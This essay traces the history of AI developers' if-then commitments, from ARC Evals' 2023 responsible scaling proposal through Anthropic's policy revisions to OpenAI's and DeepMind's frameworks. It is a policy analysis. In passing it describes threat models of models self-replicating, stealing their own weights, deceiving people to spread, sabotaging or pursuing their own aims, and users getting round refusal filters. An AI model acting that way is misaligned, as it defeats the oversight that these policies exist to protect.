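# The origins of if-then commitments in AI safety, from the responsible scaling policies of 2023 to Karnofsky's 2024 paper

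## What did ARC Evals propose in 2023, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer that if one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will hold back release or further development until specified protections are in place. For example, if a model can guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon, the developer must hold back until it can stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model.

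ARC Evals, a small non-profit, worked out the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 as the "responsible scaling policy", or RSP. "Scaling" is the field's word for making AI systems more capable. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first RSP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with documents under other titles, and "frontier safety policy" is now the general name for all of them. The name "if-then commitment" took hold in 2024, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a general account of the idea.

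A trained model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the filters on the developer's public service, and train away its refusals. Mitigations, the measures that lower a model's risk, therefore include both controls on what users can get out of the model and security around the weights.

A developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out when it needs stronger protections. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm. Developers decide how often to run them based on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation spent on training with the efficiency of the training methods, since both improve models. In 2023, Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, for example after doubling the computation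 and using methods twice as efficient.

### Who wrote it, and when

ARC Evals began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and specialised in testing whether models could act on their own. It set out the idea publicly in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which now appears under the organisation's later name, METR. According to METR's list of updates, the group announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, published the post on 26 September, and became METR on 4 December. In the post's acknowledgements, it credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who led its policy work, for help with framing and language.

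Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before the post, but the accompanying announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that had inspired Anthropic's approach. Anthropic (2023) also described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were then developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. This is good evidence, because a company that had published first had little reason to give the credit away. It is less certain when the work began. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, put the first formulation in early 2023, with Christiano among the advisers, but this is a participant's recollection from two years later.

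ARC Evals proposed responsible scaling policies because developers had broad principles about caution but few specific commitments. A company that had to name the capabilities it could not yet handle would learn which protections to work on first. If several companies tried this voluntarily, regulators could later draw on tested practices and experienced people. Painter added that executives tend to see model development as essential to the business and security as a nice extra, until a written commitment makes it clear that a lack of security could one day delay the next model.

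### The five components

ARC Evals said a good responsible scaling policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It used bioweapons as an example, spelling out the protections and the response. The other three parts can be inferred from its definitions and sample wording.

The developer first sets a limit, which is an observation that would make it unsafe to continue. In ARC Evals' sample wording, the limit was a model that lets most people with any life-sciences degree do about as well at developing bioweapons as specialised PhDs do without AI. The protections must prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting the model to help with such weapons, and any malicious actor from stealing the weights or otherwise getting round the restrictions. Evaluation is a procedure for catching early signs of the capability in time to act on them.

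Without (a), the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. Without (b), it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. The rules differ because withholding a model keeps terrorists from asking it for help but doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights from the company's servers. A developer with both protections may keep deploying the model, which ARC Evals thought important because the same capabilities would probably help medical research.

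Finally, accountability means that outsiders can verify that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results, that third parties can criticise the policy, and that nobody quietly changes the limit when a model gets close to it.

The post's other example is "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals imagined computer worms that spread by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software, and that might be impractical to shut down if even a few humans helped them. Filtering users' requests does little to stop a model from stealing its own weights, so the developer would have to rely on security and, in the longer run, on good evidence that the model's aims are safe. If neither is ready, the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause further development. For far more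 dangerous capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

### The argument for common ground

ARC Evals was writing for people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and also for people who thought it too early to worry. The case for offering both groups the same policy goes roughly like this:

1. The two groups disagree about how near dangerous capabilities are, and argument alone will not settle it.
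2. They can still agree on what a developer should do if such a capability appears.
3. Tests can show whether it has appeared, early enough to act.
4. A policy tied to those tests therefore stops development if the worried group is right and leaves it alone if the sceptics are right, so both have reason to back it.

Sceptics can expect to give up little by agreeing to an if-then commitment. Painter pointed out that people who think the dangers are remote or imaginary should expect the "then" part never to come into force. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, added that the strictest terms apply only to future models, and that companies and governments are more willing to give up possible future value than value they already have.

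The worried group gets less out of it. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop at once, thought it was already time for the "then" part. To someone with that view, a promise to stop later if certain conditions are met is a concession, and agreeing on what to do if the danger appears doesn't help much.

The proposal depends mostly on the tests, though. ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. Missing a capability is worse than raising a false alarm, which wastes time and money, because the developer then continues in the mistaken belief that the model passed.

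Hubinger was fairly confident that careful engineering could produce reliable tests of what a model could do if it tried, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably what it would actually try to do. Developers can also build in a safety margin. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) who had helped draft the testing method wanted a task to count as passed if the model succeeded just 10 per cent of the time, with about $1,000 of computation spent on each task. The commenter also invited critics to argue that testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute was too infrequent, since a model might exceed the limit between tests.

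Later experience weakened the premise. Painter reported that by February 2025 METR had built research tasks meant to take human experts eight hours, and models were already doing about as well as the experts did in their first two. It was getting harder to find tests that models failed and that could therefore offer reassurance. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky conceded that the 2023 post had overestimated how much evaluations would reveal, and described a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. ARC Evals had partly allowed for such uncertainty by including in its limits observations that scaling "strongly might be" unsafe, but the developer, which is under commercial pressure, decides what counts as "strongly".

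### If rivals press ahead

ARC Evals saw that its proposal could backfire if only careful developers slowed down, so it included an exception clause. In some scenarios, a developer may continue past its own limits if it believes that the risk from other developers' continued scaling is unacceptably high and it has exhausted the other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continues, it must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

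A developer that invokes the clause has to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its scaling is no longer safe. It has to say that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate catastrophic risk rather than a hypothetical future one. It has to answer for the decision to proceed, and it continues testing as before.

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had spent some months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, thought this clause nullified the commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he called it the "white knight clause". He argued that every AI company believes it is one of the responsible ones, so every company can find grounds to invoke the clause. He also did not expect the duty to inform the state to deter anyone, because a state that has left the problem to an AI company is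 paying little attention to it.

Painter later defended the clause on the grounds that it keeps companies from pretending. If several companies announce that they are breaking limits they would gladly have kept had the others done so too, he argued, governments face a coordination problem they may know how to solve. He also thought it quite likely that developers would come under pressure to break their limits because others weren't keeping theirs. The clause is therefore useful as a warning, provided companies are honest and someone pays attention. But it is a weak restraint, and Campos seems right on that point.

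### The dispute of October 2023

Campos's wider complaint was that other industries already knew how to manage risk and that ARC Evals had left out the core of it. Under standard practice, as in the international guideline ISO 31000, an organization first states how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for hazards, estimates each one and reduces it below the stated level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep core damage to once in 10,000 years. ARC Evals' bioweapons limit has no such number. Campos asked why the limit was set at most people with a life-sciences degree, and whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could develop a bioweapon. A company that calls an accident "unlikely" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so if the accident happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly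 or was unlucky.

Any number would arguably be a guess, because engineers understand reactors and nobody understands large language models. Campos accepted this difference in understanding but took it as a reason for more caution. He noted that nuclear engineers started estimating the risk of rare disasters in the 1970s, when they too had few failures to learn from. His own figures are weak evidence and show how rough such estimates would be. They come from an informal poll of forecasters and safety researchers he knew, who put the yearly chance of extinction from a system at Anthropic's next safety level at anywhere from above 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

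Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, was answering a different group of critics, those who wanted an AI pause. He argued that a pause needs a condition for ending it, because otherwise it is a permanent stop, which he did not think was realistic yet. He wanted pause advocates to press companies to write that condition into an RSP. He hoped that companies would commit to halting at certain capabilities, that governments would turn those commitments into law, and that by the time models could plausibly seize control, researchers would be able to inspect their inner workings well enough to judge them safe. If researchers could not, the rules would block further scaling until they could. He described this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

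One long reply to Hubinger argued that existing policies were far less definite. It said they amounted to promises to improve security and work out the rest later, without naming tests or consequences for the most dangerous systems. This fairly described the gap between the ideal and what existed, and Hubinger himself wanted companies to mark explicitly where the missing safety tests would go in their policies.

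Christiano conceded more to the critics than Hubinger did. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once, and that a global, enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. He was more doubtful about a pause in the West alone, because hardware would keep accumulating, allowing a faster catch-up later, and development would move to countries with laxer rules. He guessed that a very good RSP, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. When a commenter called that figure wild, he explained that he was imagining international regulation on top of the voluntary policies. He wrote that even then, people could reasonably object to calling a remaining 1 per cent risk of extinction "responsible".

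Campos and Christiano agreed that voluntary policies were not enough, but disagreed about how the policies would affect regulation. Christiano expected them to build momentum for it and give lawmakers practices to copy, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. Campos expected companies to persuade governments to accept a weak version with a reassuring name, and doubted that officials could tell the difference. Neither had much evidence, and Christiano said he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what the experts thought.

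ARC Evals edited its post on 26 October, a month after publishing it. The September version had called RSPs "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Leahy and Gabe singled out that phrase for making a halt sound extreme. The new version referred to "broad appeal" instead. ARC Evals had originally ranked RSPs among the most promising ways to reduce catastrophic risk. It now called them an improvement on "business as usual" and a first step for companies, and said that it had not designed them for policymakers and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also added the parenthesis "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" to its summary of the common-ground argument. The original post had said that adopting an RSP signalled that a developer "will in fact" notice danger and react, but the edited version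 said that it would "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to do so.

The reason, according to a footnote, was that readers had worried ARC Evals would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if one could be achieved globally and reliably. ARC Evals left the summary of the five components unchanged and kept both the exception clause and the name that Campos and Christiano had each questioned.

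## What did Anthropic's first policy commit it to, and did the commitment hold?

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level sets the precautions required for models of a given capability. A chess program, for example, is at ASL-1 and requires no precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought other companies' best models probably belonged there too. These models could sometimes give information about weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Most of version 1.0 of the policy covers what Anthropic would have to do before reaching the next level, ASL-3.

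Either of two findings would put a model at ASL-3. The first was that access to it would raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe substantially beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second finding was that the model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself and survive without human help. Anthropic judged both by what a model could do after further training at up to 1 per cent of the cost of the original training, because a thief could almost certainly remove its refusals for that much.

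Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorist groups were unlikely to steal the weights and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. Before anyone used the model, world-class experts had to be unable to get seriously harmful help from it after dozens of hours of trying on each danger. ARC Evals' sample rule applied once a developer already had a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic undertook not to train one until its security was ready.

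Anthropic wrote that it would therefore "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

### How the alarm was supposed to work

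Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute increased fourfold, and it added a safety buffer so that no model would cross the danger level between tests. It aimed to set the warning threshold at the capabilities a model would reach with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous.

If the alarm goes off at 100 units of effective compute, the danger level is 600. A model tested at 99 units passes. Its next test, at 396 units, sets off the alarm, and the model would still need about one and a half times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic wanted that remaining margin so that training could continue while staff ran the tests, which are slow.

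This works only if the buffer is sixfold. If it is threefold, the danger level is 300, and the model passes it between the two tests without anyone noticing. Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold figure, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly.

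The arithmetic also assumes that the tests show the best a model can do, but some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic tracked effective compute by measures such as how well a model predicts text, which would not reflect improvements in the tools the model is given. If better tools helped as much as doubling effective compute, the model at 396 units would perform like one at 792. Anthropic therefore promised to test every three months as well, regardless of any change in effective compute.

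For autonomy, Anthropic published a provisional version of the test itself. Each task would take a competent specialist two to eight hours. Some were mock cyberattacks on machines set up for the purpose, and one was ordinary programming. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. This threshold was deliberately low. If the tasks were all equally hard, a model that succeeded in about 7 per cent of its attempts would be expected to pass half the tasks, because its chance of failing ten times in a row would be 0.93 to the tenth power, or roughly a half.

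Anthropic set no such number for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which capabilities mattered and how to test for them, and it acknowledged that there was disagreement at every stage.

### From alarm to pause

If the alarm went off and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would put it in place and continue training. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff worked out how dangerous the model was. If the alarm proved premature, they would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place. If a model was already past the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and convene a group including the chief executive and the head of information security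 to decide whether to delete them.

The policy also covered a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, though it expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The weakness in this commitment is that Anthropic would judge whether an alarm about its own model was premature while an expensive training run was paused.

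The policy's emergency exception was narrower than ARC Evals' clause on reckless rivals. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Amending the policy was much easier. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it. The company expected most changes to be small, but the same procedure applied to large ones.

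### What changed before 2026

Anthropic reworked much of this in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped the sixfold buffer because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and the company extended the three-month interval to six months.

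Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 protections for models that reached the autonomy trigger. Reaching it would now prompt closer study and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such modest autonomy did not warrant the protections. That may well be right, but it was the only trigger with a number attached, and an outsider could have checked it more easily than a "substantial" rise in the risk of misuse. Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

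A footnote in version 2.0 mattered more for the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. This was close to the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out, and it made every safeguard in the policy conditional in principle. Many people still read the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

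In version 1.0, Anthropic also pledged to define ASL-4, including its warning signs, before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know its next stopping point. It dropped that pledge in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision did add thresholds beyond ASL-3, though, including one for helping moderately resourced states to develop weapons. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections.

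Anthropic first used ASL-3 two months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. This is the best evidence that the policy had an effect, because Anthropic had named the protections before it had a model that might require them and put them in place once it had one.

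Anthropic had also just made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by employees with sophisticated skills or employees under pressure from a foreign state. Before that, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons-related misuse was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for getting round the filters than from a theft. In 2023, it had treated theft as the main reason for the security.

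By February 2026, the difficulty had moved to the threshold for AI research. Under the policy then in force, if a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

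### The withdrawal

The opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, has no such promise.

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops development to work on safety while the others carry on, it argued, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

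Williams and Freund also report a reason to do with honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The February statement about Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for this incentive to influence the company's judgment, but it doesn't show that the incentive did so.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of precautions that it recommends to the whole industry and a shorter list that it commits to following on its own. The company will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, a level that older versions of the policy had reserved for ASL-4.

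Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it argues for going ahead largely because rivals' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. In a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap", Anthropic sets itself public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It has met some of them. One was to build an internal method for getting round its own biological-weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

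An appendix on competitors still contains promises to delay. These apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

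Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop unless there was an emergency. Since February 2026, it continues unless its rivals are far behind or demonstrably safe, so it doesn't have to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic was worried about that situation, and it is the one in which an outsider would most want a company to stop.

### Was it ever a commitment?

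Critics complained that Anthropic had let its promise look firmer than it was, and that the promise was never a commitment because Anthropic could rewrite it. The text of version 1.0 partly supports them, since the board could change anything in it. Anyone who relied on the promise in 2023 had to trust that Anthropic would be reluctant to be seen withdrawing it.

Williams and Freund point out that breaking Anthropic's promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that keeping it would have sent a believable signal that the danger was serious. They do not expect the same effect from a report that concludes the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will cite its example when they weaken their own.

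Still, they came round to the change after first reacting negatively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and say so, which they thought was the best option. Their argument depends on their existing belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause whatever it had written. If that is correct, the public lost little except a false assurance. Nobody can now check whether the belief was correct, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it covered arose.

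### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April 2026, it stated explicitly that it was still free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, goes a little further by saying that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover. The same version redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic conceded had been hard to define precisely. The company will consider the threshold met if AI could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate that is plausibly due to automation and likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have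 to grow about 81-fold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

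So Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, nine months after it stopped promising to pause at one. This fits the argument that the old policy discouraged such declarations, but it fits equally well with the models having improved. The declaration committed Anthropic mainly to ambitious security research, fuller logging of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and outside review of its reports, which is much less than it might once have required.

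Anthropic chose to slow down that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said the delay was chiefly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

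Version 1.0 required Anthropic to secure the weights before training for ASL-3. Six weeks is a significant delay when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down unless bound to. But Anthropic chose when to start and will choose when to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

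## How did OpenAI and Google DeepMind change the pattern?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tied protections to dangerous capabilities, as ARC Evals had proposed, but each made a looser commitment. OpenAI allowed itself to release a dangerous model if it judged that the safeguards worked well enough. DeepMind described the dangerous capabilities in some detail but mostly put off saying how it would respond to them.

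### How much came from ARC Evals

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. In it, OpenAI recognised other organisations "for contributing to action in this space too" by publishing responsible scaling policies, and linked to ARC Evals' post. So OpenAI knew of the proposal and saw its own framework as the same kind of document, though it did not say that it had taken the design from ARC Evals. The voluntary safety commitments it had made in July 2023, two months before ARC Evals' post, gave it another reason to write such a document.

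DeepMind probably got the idea from ARC Evals indirectly, through the British government's version, which is the only one it credited. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed it. This was the British government's term from the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, for which it asked companies to publish their safety policies. The term is very close to ARC Evals' own, and DeepMind's summary of the approach includes many of the same steps: identify the dangerous levels of capability, test for them, plan mitigations in advance and involve outsiders where appropriate. The summary does not include stopping if the mitigations are late.

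Both companies also did their own evaluation work. OpenAI had a Preparedness team to run its tests. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) reports that DeepMind had built a set of tests for models that act on their own and tried them on its best systems. DeepMind had also asked expert forecasters when models would gain further capabilities. A company with tests like these could have arrived at capability thresholds by itself. It is less obvious that it would also have publicly promised to hold a model back, so the acknowledgements are better evidence of outside influence on the promise than on the testing.

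Later documents give firmer evidence of borrowing. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a Meta framework partly informed its criteria for which capabilities to track, and that its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with policies of this kind, including Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The first common element it named was a capability threshold that calls for new mitigations.

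### OpenAI's test of the risk left over

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI called the categories a minimal set of "tripwires", a word Karnofsky later used too.

Each model got two ratings in each category. The pre-mitigation rating measured the worst that testers could get from the model without safeguards, including from versions they had trained further for the misuse in question. Testers repeated the same evaluations with the safeguards on to get the post-mitigation rating. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation risk was medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below.

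Suppose that OpenAI has just trained a model that, without safeguards, would enable someone with one introductory biology course to create a biological weapon. Its pre-mitigation rating for CBRN is "high". (If it only helped existing experts to make a known weapon, the rating would be "medium".) The framework then works like this:

1. OpenAI must already have tightened its security against theft of the weights. This rule depends on the pre-mitigation rating, since a thief gets the model without its safeguards.
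2. OpenAI cannot release the model as it is. It might train the model to refuse such requests, block them with filters, or offer the model only to trusted users.
3. Testers repeat the evaluations on the protected model. If the post-mitigation rating comes out as "medium", OpenAI may release it.
4. If the rating is still "high", OpenAI must keep the model back, but it may go on training it.

The underlying model stays just as capable throughout this process, so whether the public gets it depends on the company's opinion of the safeguards. If the testers know no way around the refusals, the model looks safe, but a user who finds one a week later has the "high" model. OpenAI promised to test the safeguarded model against the worst case it knew of, but that leaves out tricks nobody has discovered yet. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned the method, and in its change log it called re-running capability tests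 on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach".

Considering post-mitigation risk is sensible because harm to the public depends on what people can actually do with a model. ARC Evals also allowed release behind good protections, but only if no user could get help with such weapons. OpenAI's levels described what a model could help people do but did not specify how hard the safeguards must be to defeat.

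The rule for "critical" risk was stricter because it could stop training. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI stops training the model until it has mitigations that would keep the remaining risk at "high" or below. The rule also required dependable evidence that a "critical" model would not start tasks at that risk level unless explicitly told to.

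The Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appointed. The group made recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the decisions and could do so without hearing from the group. The board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits, but the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide when they happened, and the example scenarios make the audits conditional on OpenAI finding qualified auditors.

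### DeepMind's thresholds without protections

DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each of which is the minimum a model must be able to do to open up a particular route to severe harm. Google DeepMind defined seven of them in four domains:

- Autonomy: a model could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.
- Biosecurity: it could significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, or help an expert to develop a new one.
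- Cybersecurity: it could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as on critical national infrastructure.
- AI research: it could speed up progress substantially, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms, or automate the whole process for a fraction of the labour cost.

DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It would set the tests to trigger a warning early enough to leave a safety buffer.

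DeepMind also drew up security levels from 0 to 4 and deployment levels from 0 to 3, but it did not match them to the seven capabilities. If a model triggered the warning for helping amateurs with biological weapons, DeepMind would "formulate a response plan", and an outsider could not have predicted from the framework which levels the plan would require. For security, it might require level 1, which mostly meant tighter control over who could reach the stored model, or level 4, at which people generally could not access the weights at all. For deployment, it might require the industry's usual safeguards aimed at that capability, or near-certainty that nobody could use the capability, which DeepMind said was still an open research problem.

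If the protections were not ready in time, DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option let DeepMind continue in cases where Anthropic's first policy would have required it to stop training. It said these protocols were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security or was released to users without appropriate safeguards. DeepMind had specified the "if", but most of the "then" was undefined because it had not yet decided what security and safeguards were appropriate.

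Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, called the framework "weak and unambitious" in the title of a response that month. The framework's wording gives his criticism considerable support. DeepMind was "aiming" to test on schedule and to have the whole framework working by early 2025. It named nobody who would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It also treated autonomy as a capability people might misuse, and left the danger of a model acting against humans of its own accord to a later version.

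DeepMind defended the framework as exploratory. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the research was young, that current models did not yet pose these risks, and that the company expected to match protections to thresholds as it tried the framework out. They added that strong protections can slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from people. These are good reasons to expect the thresholds to change, but weaker reasons to leave the protections undecided, because DeepMind had already written the two scales and could have assigned provisional levels.

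### The first versions compared

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | "High" or "critical" risk in any of four categories | An early warning for any of seven CCLs |
| Test interval | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
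| Consequence | No training without the required security; no release while experts can get seriously harmful help | No release above "medium" post-mitigation risk; no further development above "high" | A response plan; if protections are late, a hold or "additional protocols" |
| Decision-maker | Anthropic judges its own tests; the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not named |
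| Exception | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | None | None for rivals' conduct |

If effective compute rises a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule requires about six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and DeepMind's two, not counting tests scheduled by date. But frequent testing helps only if a bad result leads to a definite response, and Anthropic had promised the most about how it would respond.

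A company needs an exception clause when it has made a promise that could force it to stop. OpenAI could instead revise its view of the safeguards, and DeepMind could choose a milder response plan, so the last row does not show that they were stricter.

### OpenAI's second version and its first "critical" model

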